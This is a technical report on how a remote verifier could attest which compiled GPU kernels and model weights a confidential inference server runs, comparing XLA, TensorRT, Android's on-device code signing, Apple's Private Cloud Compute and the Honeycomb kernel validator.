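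Two of these inputs are easy to specify too loosely. The flags and the HLO have to fix the precision of the arithmetic, because an autotuner that is free to choose will usually trade precision for speed. In the experiment with three GPU types, the autotuner used TF32, a less precise number format, in 26 of the 27 cases where it was allowed to. A model name may not be enough to specify the GPU. In *Replicating XLA Executables on different GPUs*, Moriarity (2020) asked why XLA would only run an executable on a GPU with the same name as the one it was compiled on. Sanjoy Das replied that the autotuner picked convolution algorithms whose working memory fitted on the GPU, so two chips of the same generation could need different executables.

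The verifier may not need a GPU. XLA's command-line tool `hlo-opt` accepts a text file that describes the target GPU, loads saved autotuning results, and compiles as far as PTX. A verifier without a GPU could compare the PTX and rely on the measured NVIDIA software to translate it into machine code. *Features and diagnostics*, from the documentation for MaxText, Google's JAX code for training language models, seems to contradict this, since it requires a GPU host of the same type for compiling in advance. This is probably because MaxText saves a complete program that other machines can load, while `hlo-opt` prints an intermediate stage. Compiling a large model takes up to a few minutes, and the verifier has to do it only once for each set of inputs.

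### Are the bytes identical?

Nobody seems to have published a test that compiles a model twice in this way and compares the hashes of the executables. OpenXLA presents its flags as a way to make compilation deterministic, but it describes only the choice of kernels and doesn't promise identical files.

The AlphaFold test comes closest. It made 300 predictions, using five random seeds for each of 60 targets, then recompiled and made them all again. Recompiling changed some of the results when autotuning was on, but all 300 output files were identical when it was off. This is good evidence that timing caused the differences, but like PyTorch's test of its deterministic mode, it didn't compare the compiled files. These could still have differed, because different configurations can produce the same output. In the work on three GPU types, 72 candidate configurations for one kind of matrix multiplication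 produced only four distinct outputs on a single GPU.

A compiler can also vary its output for reasons unrelated to timing. *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes compiling a very short file twice with NVCC, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, and getting two different SHA-256 hashes because NVCC gave a variable a new internal name each time. XLA generates its kernels through LLVM, not NVCC, so this isn't evidence against XLA, but it shows why somebody has to run the test.

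*A Developer's Guide to Debugging JAX on Cloud TPUs* (Tan, Kang and Narasimham, 2026) includes a log in which the TPU software gives each executable a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Machines working on the same job should have matching fingerprints, and Google's diagnostic software reports a mismatch as a likely cause when a job hangs. MaxText's *Troubleshooting* says mismatches happen "occasionally", and OpenXLA's *Debugging Workflow* calls them a likely bug in XLA or in the way JAX builds the graph. So engineers normally expect identical compilation on TPUs, although none of this documentation says which bytes the fingerprint covers.

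If XLA's GPU executables turned out to vary, a verifier could still approve the five inputs, provided that the attested machine did the compiling itself with a measured copy of XLA and recorded a hash of each input. The verifier would then trust that compilation instead of repeating it. Neither method catches a fault in XLA itself, such as the miscompilation Anthropic found in its own service, because everyone who uses the same compiler gets the same error.

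### JAX's cache key as a description of the model

JAX already computes something close to an approved description of a model. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* lists what goes into the key under which it stores an executable:

- the unoptimized HLO;
- the version of jaxlib, the library that contains JAX's compiled parts;
- the relevant XLA flags;
- the number and arrangement of the devices, with the GPU's name;
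- the compression method for the stored file;
- a string from a function that the user can replace, empty by default.

This covers $G$, $V$, most of $F$ and part of $D$. It leaves out $A$, so two machines with different autotuning results can store different executables under the same key, as with torch.compile. The user could avoid this by having the function return a hash of the autotuning file as the string, which would make $A$ part of the key.

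The key uses the HLO from before optimization, so the autotuner can't change the key. MaxText's *HLO Graph Diff Verification Testing* describes an automatic test that Google's engineers use to catch accidental changes to the model. The test compiles the training program, writes out its HLO and compares this line by line with an approved copy. Even tiny differences between installed libraries can break the match, so MaxText recommends generating the approved copies in one locked environment. Upgrading JAX or XLA usually means replacing those copies. An allowlist of HLO hashes would need the same upkeep.

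Some models have no stable HLO. If a JAX program calls back into ordinary Python, its HLO contains a pointer to the Python function, and that pointer changes from run to run. JAX doesn't cache such programs. `custom_partitioning`, which lets programmers decide how to divide an operator among devices, also puts a changing pointer in the HLO, so the program gets a new cache key on every run. Programmers can avoid this by wrapping the operator in another JAX function, `shard_map`.

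The HLO also omits any value that the program receives only when it runs. In MaxText's training program, for example, the learning-rate schedule becomes part of the compiled program, but the optimizer setting `adam_b1` is an input, and the compiler receives only its shape. Approving the HLO would therefore fix the schedule, but `adam_b1` could still change. Model weights are usually inputs too, so they need their own hash, as with torch.compile.

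Like PyTorch 2.6's loader, the cache loader in JAX (2021) doesn't check a stored entry against an expected hash. Each entry begins with four bytes that record how long compilation took, so even if XLA produced identical executables on two machines, their cache files could have different hashes. A verifier would have to decompress the entry, remove those four bytes and hash the rest.

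## TensorRT: one engine file that differs from build to build

TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for running trained models, compiles a model into one file called an engine, which is easier to hash than torch.compile's several caches. But two builds of the same model on the same GPU can produce different engines, so a verifier has to approve one particular file or find a way to keep the compiler's choices the same between builds.

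### How TensorRT builds an engine

The builder first parses the network, often from a file in ONNX, an open format for operator graphs. It then fuses layers (TensorRT's name for operators). Each remaining layer has several candidate implementations, called tactics, which may use different algorithms or add numbers in a different order. By default the builder runs each tactic at least four times and keeps the one with the lowest average time, according to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*. Finally it serializes the result, writing it out as one file. The build takes seconds for a small network and tens of minutes or more for a large one.

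The engine contains the model graph, the compiled tactics and almost all the weights, as NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains. Its hash therefore covers more than the hash of an XLA executable, since the executable usually doesn't contain the weights. The engine's hash doesn't normally cover plugins, custom layers implemented as native code in separate libraries. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* tells users to treat these libraries with the same care as application binaries, so a measured disk image should include them, along with TensorRT itself.

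NVIDIA also warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code on both the GPU and the host, since the file format has no sandbox. As with PyTorch's pickled cache entries, an engine has to be checked before it is loaded.

### Noise in the timings

NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that when two tactics are about equally fast, "system noise can determine which one is chosen", and that separate builds typically produce engines whose results are not bit-identical.

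The engine files also differ from build to build. In *Converting an .etlt to .engine Is deterministic?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user ran the same command twice on an object-detection model and got engines of two different sizes. The first person to reply said the conversion should be deterministic, but agreed after checking that it wasn't, and later attributed the difference to tactics. The user had wanted identical engines on two platforms.

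NVIDIA suggests locking the GPU's clock speed and averaging over more runs, for instance eight instead of four. Both make the builder more likely to repeat the same choice, but neither guarantees it. Two builders that share a GPU also disturb each other's timings.

### Why an engine may not load elsewhere

By default, NVIDIA guarantees an engine only on the operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. The kernels are machine code for one type of GPU, and the rest of the file is written for one version of the runtime, the part of TensorRT that loads and runs engines.

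NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* describes what TensorRT checks when it loads an engine. The engine contains the full TensorRT version number and the compute capability of the GPU it was built on, a number that identifies the features of a GPU generation. If either differs on the system loading the engine, loading fails. TensorRT also compares properties such as the L2 cache size and the number of processors on the GPU, but only warns if they differ. So an engine built on an RTX 4080 will usually run on an RTX 4090, though perhaps a little more slowly than one built on the 4090.

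Matching hardware isn't always enough for an engine to be reused. In *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, a user described building engines in 2025 on one Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for use outside data centres, and shipping them to the other Orins in a fleet. ONNX Runtime, the software that ran the models, split a model into about 18 engines, and at startup a device rebuilt between 0 and 17 of them, depending on the model. The versions matched exactly. The log contained a warning against using an engine "across different models of devices", although all the computers were the same device model.

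Someone later replied that an engine should load directly if the TensorRT version and GPU architecture match, and that memory use doesn't matter. Nobody in the thread found the cause. The warning alone doesn't explain the rebuilding, because NVIDIA says TensorRT continues after a warning of this kind. ONNX Runtime may therefore have been responsible. In August 2026, users on NVIDIA's forum were still asking whether engines are portable between identical Jetsons.

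If the approved engine won't load on an attested server, the serving software should stop rather than rebuild it, because a rebuild would put unapproved code into service, as a missed key in Mega-Cache would.

### Compatibility modes

TensorRT can build engines that run more widely, at some cost in speed:

| Mode | What the engine can run on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute capability | Other GPUs with that compute capability | May be slower than a default engine |
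| Ampere and later | GPUs from the Ampere generation (2020) onwards | Usually slower than the mode above |
| Version-compatible | Later versions of TensorRT | May be slower, and by default adds CPU code to the engine |

The hardware modes are slower because TensorRT has to leave out some of the fastest tactics, such as those that use instructions only one architecture has. These modes would not have helped the Jetson user, because JetPack, the Jetson's software, doesn't support them. The current release, TensorRT 11.5, extends the Ampere mode to Arm servers, including those with NVIDIA's GH200 and Grace Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA's download page.

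A version-compatible engine contains a small runtime, which TensorRT loads into the application's process. The application must first set `engine_host_code_allowed` to mark the file as trusted. The engine's hash covers the embedded runtime, so this code is measured too. A stricter policy would exclude the runtime from the engine with the flag `kEXCLUDE_LEAN_RUNTIME` and put it, at about 40 MiB, in the measured disk image, so that all the CPU code is in place before boot.

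These modes can reduce the number of entries in an allowlist. A service that uses four types of GPU and three versions of TensorRT could need twelve default engines for each model, or just one if a single compatible engine covered every combination.

### Fixing the tactics

TensorRT can save its measurements in a timing cache, which serves a similar purpose to XLA's autotuning file. An ordinary timing cache records how long each tactic took for each layer configuration, and later builds reuse those times instead of measuring again.

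An editable timing cache goes further and lets the developer choose the tactic:

1. Build the engine with the flag `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE`, and keep both the log and the cache. For each layer, the log lists a key, the available tactics and the one that TensorRT selected.
2. Pick a tactic for a layer and write it into the cache under the layer's key, with the function `update`. The editable cache allows only one tactic per layer.
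3. Build again with the same flags and the edited cache. TensorRT now uses the assigned tactic, whatever the timings would have favoured.

Suppose tactics A and B for a layer take 41.0 and 41.1 microseconds. If the developer writes B into the cache, every build uses B, which adds 0.1 microseconds each time the layer runs. If the layer can't use the assigned tactic, the next build reports an error, according to NVIDIA's *nvinfer1::ITimingCache Class Reference*.

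The cache may not cover every layer. NVIDIA lists the supported layer types, such as convolution, matrix multiplication and softmax, and plans to add more. When the builder finds no entry for a layer, it times the layer and adds the result to the cache, so a developer can detect this by checking whether the cache grew during the build. TensorRT 11.1 added a Global Performance Tuner, which tries different internal builder settings and benchmarks whole engines. Anyone who uses it would presumably have to record its chosen settings as well as the tactics.

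By default, a TensorRT timing cache also stores compiled code. This makes it more dangerous than XLA's autotuning file, because someone who can edit the cache might be able to insert their own kernel. The flag `kDISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE` leaves the code out, and a verifier who approves timing caches should probably require it.

### What explicit precisions settle

In TensorRT 10, alternative implementations of a layer could "even run at different precisions", according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. Timing noise could therefore determine whether a layer used 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, which usually affects the output more than changing the order of additions. Since version 11.0, the model must specify the precision of its tensors, and TensorRT uses that precision.

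This removes precision from the builder's search. If a layer had two possible precisions, three data layouts and four kernels for each combination, the builder would have 24 candidates in the old system and 12 in the new one. TensorRT still tunes the kernels and the layout, which is the order in which a tensor's numbers lie in memory. One flag, `kTF32`, still affects precision by determining whether 32-bit layers may use the less precise TF32 arithmetic, so a verifier has to know the builder's flags as well as the model.

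### Do fixed tactics give identical files?

NVIDIA presents fixed tactics as a way to get the same kernels from run to run, which is a weaker guarantee than getting a byte-identical engine file. Its reference page for the timing cache, from version 10.14, lists as a known issue that reusing a cache "may not guarantee stable engine build reproducibility in all cases."

Explicit precisions may have solved part of this. *ITimingCache* on docs.rs documents the same class in TensorRT-RTX, an edition for PC graphics cards. Its warning is narrower: tactics and formats may vary between builds with the same cache "if weak typing is used", meaning that TensorRT is free to choose precisions. TensorRT 11 no longer allows weak typing. But this warning also covers only tactics and formats, so it doesn't guarantee that the engine file will be identical.

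The forum reply about the object-detection model called the result "deterministic" if saved tactics are loaded, but did not mention comparing hashes. In an older thread, *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition*, a reply said that the file depends on the chosen implementations and that it would be unexpected for one engine to serialize in different ways. That is mildly encouraging, but it concerns serializing one finished engine, not building it twice.

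Two engines built with the same tactics could still differ in small details, such as the numbers in the names TensorRT gives fused layers (for example, `__mye15868_conv_act_pool_myl0_2`). If those numbers depended on the order in which parallel parts of the builder finished, the engines would have different hashes. Until someone builds a model twice with an editable cache and compares the files, a verifier should count only on getting the same tactics.

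### Build once, or let each machine build

The simpler policy is to build the engine once and approve that file, as with PyTorch's ahead-of-time packages. The builder compiles the model on each type of GPU, preferably outside confidential mode because timers are unreliable in that mode, and publishes the hashes. For servers with several customers, NVIDIA similarly recommends building on a trusted host and shipping the engine over a signed, integrity-checked channel.

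This policy has two drawbacks. The builder has to make a new set of engines for each model update and, without the compatibility modes, for each TensorRT upgrade. Customers also have to trust the builder.

If each machine builds its own engine with a measured copy of TensorRT, the verifier has to approve the inputs rather than the engine, as with XLA. The inputs are the ONNX file, the TensorRT version, the flags, the GPU type and the timing cache. In a 2023 article on deployment, NVIDIA recommended a similar approach for desktop software, where developers can't predict the user's GPU. The developers ship the model with a timing cache of a few megabytes, and the user's machine builds the engine without timing anything.

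The memory limit also affects which tactics TensorRT chooses. TensorRT skips tactics that need more temporary memory than the limit allows, and the default limit is the GPU's whole memory. A developer who wants the same choices everywhere should set a fixed limit.

Building engines locally also brings back the problem of cache keys. Torch-TensorRT, which compiles parts of a PyTorch model with TensorRT, can store engines for reuse. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes the key as a SHA-256 hash of the graph's structure, the input sizes and types, and the relevant settings. The key doesn't include the tactics or the weights. Torch-TensorRT may also leave some operators for PyTorch to run, and an engine's hash doesn't cover those.

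For a server with known hardware, building the engine once is the better policy because it gives the verifier an exact file to check and keeps the compiler off the attested machine. This policy doesn't suit TensorRT-RTX, which compiles kernels when the model runs.

### Separating the code from the weights

A full engine contains both code and weights, so changing either changes the hash. With the flag `kSTRIP_PLAN`, TensorRT leaves out most of the weights, and the application supplies them later in a step called refitting. NVIDIA reports that this reduced the engine for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 6,705 MB to 29 MB.

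A verifier can then approve the code and the weights separately. Suppose a company serves eight fine-tuned versions of a model on five types of GPU. It needs 8 × 5 = 40 hashes for full engines, but only 8 + 5 = 13 if every stripped engine can take every set of weights.

By default, TensorRT optimizes a stripped engine on the assumption that it will be refitted with the original weights. To use other weights, the developer has to set the flag `kREFIT`, which makes all the weights replaceable but prevents some fusions. NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* gives the example of GELU, an activation function. If its coefficients can change, TensorRT can't fuse it with the convolution before it. The developer can preserve more fusions by marking only certain weights as replaceable.

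Recent releases also let a developer build a stripped engine from placeholders that give only the type and number of the weights. NVIDIA introduced the placeholders to save memory, but they might also let an outside auditor compile the code for a secret model without seeing most of its weights. Some constants, such as those that affect control flow, still need real values.

When TensorRT refits an engine, it checks that the new weights have the right name, count, type and layout, but a different fine-tuned version of the same model would pass these checks. The loader therefore has to hash the weights before it supplies them.

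Weights can also change after that check. Refitting alters the engine in GPU memory but leaves the file on disk and the recorded hash unchanged. A company could pass attestation with the promised weights and swap in others a minute later. The refit would not look suspicious, because refitting is normal practice. PyTorch's *Refitting TensorRT Engines with Updated Weights* suggests it for loading a new LoRA adapter (a small set of changes to a model's weights) for each request.

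One remedy is to have measured software handle every refit and record a hash of the new weights in a run-time register, though a customer would see the change only in a new quote. Another is to refit once, then save the full engine and load that copy. By default, TensorRT saves it in a form that can't be refitted again, but someone who controls the software inside the virtual machine could still load another engine or overwrite the weights in GPU memory.

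### What the engine inspector reveals

TensorRT includes an inspector that lists an engine's layers, and a build-time setting controls how much it shows. The default shows only the layers' names, and another setting hides everything. The detailed setting produces a record for each layer, and NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* includes one for a fused convolution. That record lists the name, size, type and layout of each tensor, the name of the tactic, and the seven ONNX layers that TensorRT merged into this one.

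A verifier could reconstruct much of the operator graph by matching the output names of some layers with the input names of others. The report for an engine that skipped every second layer of a language model would have visibly fewer entries. But the record gives only the sizes and types of constants such as weights, not their values, and it doesn't include the kernel's machine code. If the engine accepts varying input sizes, the report also omits tensor layouts and prints −1 for the sizes that vary.

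A more basic problem is that the inspector probably reads descriptions that the builder wrote into the engine, since the report's detail depends on a build-time setting. If so, an attacker could build a malicious engine with innocent descriptions. The inspector also works only on a loaded engine, and by then any malicious code in the file may already have run.

The inspector is more useful to an honest builder, who can compare two engines and find the layer where their tactics differ. NVIDIA's *Migrating IEngineInspector Usage from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* says the format of the inspector's report changed in version 11, so the comparison software needs upkeep. A verifier could accept the report as a description of an engine whose hash it had already approved, but not as a reason to approve the hash.

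## Android and Apple's Private Cloud Compute: two rules for generated code

A verifier that can't predict a compiled file's hash can check where the file came from instead. Android phones have done this since Android 12 (2021), because they compile some system code themselves, so nobody can list the hashes in advance. By contrast, Apple's original design for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device, allows only code that Apple signed beforehand.

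### How a phone signs its own compiled code

Much of Android consists of bytecode, which a component called the Android Runtime, or ART, compiles into machine code. Google can update ART without updating the rest of the operating system. After such an update, the phone may have to recompile the core libraries that apps rely on and the system server, the process behind most of Android's built-in services. It stores the results on its writable data partition, where an attacker could try to replace them. The Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture* describes how the phone prevents this:

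1. Early in the boot, just after the data partition becomes available, a program called odsign starts another program, odrefresh. Both come from storage that dm-verity protects.
2. odrefresh compares the compiled files with the installed versions of ART and the system code. If the files are missing or out of date, it compiles new ones.
3. odsign hashes each new file and writes the hashes into a list, `odsign.info`.
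4. odsign signs the list with a key that works only at this stage of the boot.
5. On later boots, odsign checks the signature on the list and then checks each file against the list. If a hash doesn't match, the phone deletes all the compiled files and tries to make new ones.

A Linux feature called fs-verity keeps the checks fast. It divides a file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. It also makes the file read-only. At boot, odsign compares only the root hash with its list. The operating-system kernel checks each block when a program reads it, and this also catches changes made after the boot check. The same method would suit compiled models, because a server could start loading a large TensorRT engine without hashing the whole file first.

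An attacker who could sign a list could approve any file, so Android limits when the signing key can be used. It divides the boot into numbered levels, and odsign creates its key at level 30, when only trusted code is running. The level rises before an attacker can run any code. After that, Keystore, Android's key service, refuses to use the old key or create another one for level 30, and odsign rejects keys from any other level.

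On phones with version 4.0 of Keymaster, the interface to the phone's secure key hardware, each level has a secret derived from the previous one:

$$K_{i+1} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_i, c)$$

Here HKDF is a one-way function for deriving keys, and $c$ is a fixed string. Keystore applies the function thirty times to get from $K_0$ to $K_{30}$, encrypts odsign's key with $K_{30}$, and erases $K_{30}$ when the level rises. Nobody can recover $K_{30}$ from $K_{31}$, and the hardware allows only one use of $K_0$ per boot. In this version, an attacker who had already defeated the phone's file system and access controls could create a new once-per-boot key and put it in Keystore's database. Later versions prevent this by allowing $K_0$ to be created only in early boot.

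If recompilation also fails, Android falls back to just-in-time compilation, in which ART compiles code in memory as the phone runs. odsign doesn't sign that code, because it signs only the files that the phone keeps between boots. Android relies on ART itself for everything else. A GPU server with the same fallback could run kernels that aren't on any signed list.

### CompOS: compiling in a separate virtual machine

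Compiling during boot delays the first start after an update. CompOS ("Compilation OS", according to Esper) moves the work into a protected virtual machine that can run before the phone restarts. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use cases*, the virtual machine treats the rest of Android as an untrusted client. Android stores the input and output files and can make the compilation fail, but it can't otherwise change the result. If the compilation fails, the phone compiles at boot as before.

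The virtual machine checks each input file against a trusted fs-verity hash. These hashes come from a package that is part of the virtual machine's identity, and the virtual machine's signing key depends on that identity. A virtual machine with a different compiler or different approved inputs should therefore have a different key. After each update, Android starts the virtual machine again early in the next boot to confirm that the signature came from the expected key.

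The service runs odrefresh and then signs every file in the output folder, according to its source code (Android Open Source Project, 2021). It also supplies its public key and an attestation chain, a series of certificates that could let another party check which software holds the key. These are closer to what a remote verifier needs than odsign's signature, which the phone checks for itself.

In an older version of the compilation code, also from the Android Open Source Project (2021), CompOS did not check one compiler setting, the "compiler filter", which determines how thoroughly ART compiles the code in advance. According to a comment in the code, an attacker could use this setting to slow the phone down, but the developers considered that out of scope. Leaving a setting unchecked would be riskier with a GPU compiler, where a setting can reduce the precision of the arithmetic.

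CompOS still exists, but it's hard to tell how much phones use it. The Android Open Source Project calls it optional, so a manufacturer can leave it out. The project's code repository records a change to the CompOS command tool, and the reversal of that change, in November 2024 (Android Open Source Project, 2024). APKMirror's *Download CompOS 17 APK* (2026) offers a copy from a beta build of Android 17 for the Pixel 8 Pro, uploaded in March 2026, and an Android 16 version from August 2025. So Google was still including CompOS in at least some of its system images this year, though that doesn't establish that those phones compile anything with it.

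### What the signature proves

A valid signature from odsign or CompOS shows that approved code produced the signed bytes from approved inputs, but not that the compiler was correct. If a bug in ART turns a correct program into a faulty one, odsign will sign the faulty version on every phone that compiles it. The signature is also reliable only if nobody took control of the compiler while it was running, since odsign and CompOS sign whatever files the compiler outputs. A verifier who doesn't want to trust the compiler has to examine the binary itself, as the Honeycomb system does.

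### A signed manifest for GPU kernels

Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for machine-learning compilers, so what follows is an inference from how Android's scheme and confidential virtual machines work.

The virtual machine would boot from a measured image that contains the compiler, a small signing program and a loader. Before the server accepted any requests, the signing program would hash the operator graph, check the hash against an approved list, and run the compiler. It would then hash the compiler's output, write a manifest and sign it. The loader would refuse any file whose hash wasn't in a valid manifest.

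| Entry in the manifest | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the operator graph | The files could belong to a different model |
| Measurement of the compiler's image | A modified or outdated compiler could have made the files |
| Compiler settings, with any autotuning file | Someone could have chosen less precise arithmetic |
| GPU type and driver version | The server could load files made for other hardware |
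| Hash of each output file, including wrappers | An attacker could replace a file after compilation |

A TDX machine has no equivalent of Android's boot levels, but its signed quote could serve the same purpose. The quote has a field that software can fill with its own data. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source confidential service for language models, uses this field to tie a server's encryption key to its attestation. The compile stage could put a hash of the manifest in this field, so that the quote served as the signature and there was no separate key to steal. The compile stage would then extend a run-time register before starting the server. Any later quote would contain the new register value, so software that took over the server couldn't pass off its own manifest as one from the compile stage.

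In the earlier example of `relu(x @ W + b)`, a verifier who relied on manifests would accept the legitimate files from Monday and Tuesday and reject the attacker's replacement on Wednesday. The allowlist doesn't need output hashes, so it stays the same length even if a model with forty kernels could compile in $3^{40}$ ways.

The manifest is most useful when compiled files leave the virtual machine, for example when one server compiles a model and a hundred others load the result. A server that compiles at every start and keeps the output in its own encrypted memory doesn't need a manifest to stop an attacker who can only write to disks. But it starts more slowly, and its customers get no record of which kernels it ran.

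### Where the comparison with a phone breaks down

*JITterFlip* (2026), a study of fault attacks on language-model servers, points out that batch sizes and tensor shapes vary as requests arrive and finish. A server may therefore need new code after the compile stage has ended. Under Android's rule, it could no longer sign that code. The simplest solution is to compile everything before the first request, as vLLM does, and return an error if a request needs anything else.

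A separate compile machine, like CompOS, could instead sign new manifests at any time. Customers wouldn't have to approve each new kernel, because they would already have approved the compile machine and the loader. But the compile machine would probably need its own GPU for autotuning. In the OpenPcc prototype, the H100 belongs to a single virtual machine, and confidential mode blocks outside access to its memory.

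Customers who want to see each new kernel could ask for another quote. In tests of the prototype, attesting the CPU and GPU together took about two seconds, and each result was valid for five minutes. Two seconds is short compared with the minutes a large model can take to compile, but a customer might learn of a new kernel only after it had processed several requests.

Autotuning also gives the host some influence over the output. Timings are already unreliable in confidential mode, and the host schedules the virtual machine's CPUs, so it could disturb them further and cause autotuning to choose a slower candidate. Asad and Grunseid note that the GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation succeeds, so the compile stage would also have to attest the GPU before timing anything.

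The host couldn't add its own kernel this way, but it could favour one of the candidates that the approved compiler had generated. In most cases the worst result would be a slower server, and CompOS's developers were willing to accept slower performance on a phone. But if one candidate had a numerical bug, a host that knew about it could try to get that candidate chosen. Supplying fixed autotuning results as an approved input would prevent this.

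A bigger problem is that the verifier has to trust a lot of software. For torch.compile, this includes Python, PyTorch, Triton, LLVM and NVIDIA's own tools, some of them closed-source. A flaw in any of these might let an attacker use a malicious graph to take over the compiler and write their own kernel into the output folder, where the signing program would sign it. Checking the graph against an allowlist first makes this much harder, because the attacker would need to get the malicious graph approved. CompOS also runs the compiler in a sandbox, though according to a note in the older code, the sandbox should be more restrictive.

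The loader is also harder to enforce than Android's file check. A program that can call CUDA can send a kernel to the GPU without opening any of the files that the loader checks. An attacker who took over the server process could bypass a loader running inside it. The loader would therefore have to run as a separate component, and the server process would have to lose its direct access to the GPU.

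### Apple's rule: no new code at run time

Apple avoids most of these difficulties by not generating code on the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its operating systems. Each server can run only code in its "trust cache", a list of code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The same controls stop programs from creating JIT mappings, areas of memory that hold newly generated code, so the server can't compile new code or accept injected code.

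Apple also records the measurements (hashes) of all this code in a public log that it can add to but can't edit without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or when an update becomes available if that is sooner. The logged hashes prevent Apple from switching to a different binary afterwards, but people may use the software before outside researchers can examine it.

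This rule is much simpler for a verifier than a signed manifest, because every acceptable hash exists before the server starts. It suits a company like Apple, which controls both the hardware and the models and can compile each model in advance for the few chips it uses. A cloud service with many GPU types and frequent model changes would have more files to prepare.

It isn't clear how the rule applies to GPU code. Apple writes that "all code that can run on the node" must be in the trust cache, a phrase that could include GPU kernels. But blocking JIT mappings only restricts what the CPU executes, and a CPU treats a GPU kernel as data. Apple may have another control for kernels, but doesn't mention one when describing these protections.

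### Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs

The question became more pressing in June 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google Cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs that use TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's requirements are unchanged. It counts everything from firmware to application code as part of the system users must trust, and its devices will accept only software Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple promised to publish all binaries, but it planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

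Neither Apple's announcement nor *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) mentions GPU kernels or compilation at run time. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe Google's side of the project, including an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation and run in confidential mode.

Apple could compile every kernel in advance and include it in the published image, which would extend the 2024 rule to NVIDIA's hardware. It could also publish a compiler and let each server generate kernels at startup, but then the published binaries wouldn't include all the code that handles requests. Apple's promise to publish all binaries fits the first approach better but doesn't rule out the second. TDX and NVIDIA's attestation don't prevent a server from generating code, so Apple would need its own software to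 enforce a ban.

Apple's security guide might eventually settle the matter. In July 2026, InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reported that Apple planned to update the guide later that year. The chapter titles recorded by ConductAtlas don't mention GPU kernels, runtime compilation or Google Cloud, though a chapter such as "Stateless Inference" could cover them. Researchers could also look for a GPU compiler in the published images. If they found none, the servers would be much less likely to generate kernels.

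Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists bounty categories for accidental data disclosure, attacks through user requests, and physical or internal access. These categories concentrate on privacy, and none is specifically for a kernel that gives worse answers but leaks no data. A customer who suspected a company of substituting a cheaper model would worry about that kind of kernel.

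### Other confidential services

Other companies have published less. OpenPcc compares six designs for private inference, including Apple's, Google's Private AI Compute and a design from Anthropic. It reports that Google and Anthropic have published neither source code nor binaries, and that Anthropic has given only a high-level description. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the software to see how either company treats compiled kernels. OpenPcc gives Apple partial credit for reproducible builds, because Apple publishes its binaries but not all of the source code and build process that outsiders would need to rebuild them.

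None of the comparison's seven criteria specifically addresses code that a server generates after it boots. The one on reproducible builds comes closest. It requires published source and build settings for "every binary inside the trust boundary", which, read literally, includes kernels compiled at run time. *OpenPcc* gives its own system full marks on this criterion, but its descriptions of the server, the client's checks and the possible attacks don't mention such kernels.

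The prototype serves an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vLLM, which normally uses torch.compile. If the prototype used torch.compile, it probably generated new kernels at each start, because it keeps nothing on disk. An attacker with access to the host's disks would then have had no stored kernels to replace.

Its customers would still have to rely on a measured copy of vLLM. The prototype's security analysis assumes that the attestation covers the application code, but the client's listed checks include only one hash of the virtual machine's software, for the firmware that starts the operating system. Unless the firmware or another check also verifies the operating system and vLLM, the client can't be sure which compiler made the kernels.

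## Honeycomb: checking what a GPU binary can do instead of its hash

Honeycomb, a research system for AMD GPUs, analyses a kernel's machine code when an application loads it, and accepts the kernel only after proving that it will stay within its permitted memory. Because this check doesn't rely on the kernel's hash or origin, customers don't have to trust the compiler at all, whereas a verifier who accepts a signed manifest has to trust every part of it.

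Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed Honeycomb so that applications that distrust each other could share one GPU. They assume an attacker who controls the compiler, the operating system, the hypervisor and the GPU driver, and can tamper with the server's main memory. They trust only the GPU's own memory, the processor's confidential-computing features and Honeycomb itself.

### The rules for a kernel

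Honeycomb's validator has to prove three things about each kernel:

- It never reads a register before writing to it, presumably because the register could still hold another application's data.
- Every memory access stays in a region where the kernel may make that kind of access.
- Every jump goes to the start of a basic block, a run of instructions that the GPU always enters at the top.

Honeycomb divides each application's GPU memory into four regions, and kernels have full access only to the "private" region. The machine code and the arguments are in a region that kernels can read but not modify, so a kernel can't pass the check and then rewrite itself.

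### One kernel, worked through

Mai and colleagues use a kernel called `fill` as their example. It writes a number `b` into the first `n` places of an array. A GPU runs many copies of a kernel at once, called threads, and groups them into blocks. Here there are 128 blocks of 256 threads. Thread $t$ of block $g$ computes the index $256g + t$ and, if this is less than `n`, writes `b` there. Each number takes four bytes, so the thread writes to the address

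$$A(g,t) = \text{base} + 4(256g + t) = \text{base} + 1024g + 4t.$$

This is an affine function, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each variable. It is largest when both variables are largest:

$$A(127, 255) = \text{base} + 130{,}048 + 1{,}020 = \text{base} + 131{,}068.$$

The private region is at the bottom of the address space, so the validator only has to show that the write stays below the region's top. But `base` is an argument whose value isn't known when the kernel is loaded. The kernel therefore comes with preconditions: the block size is 256, there are at most 128 blocks, and `base` is at least 131,076 bytes below the top. If these hold, no thread can write outside the region. Honeycomb checks them against the arguments at every launch.

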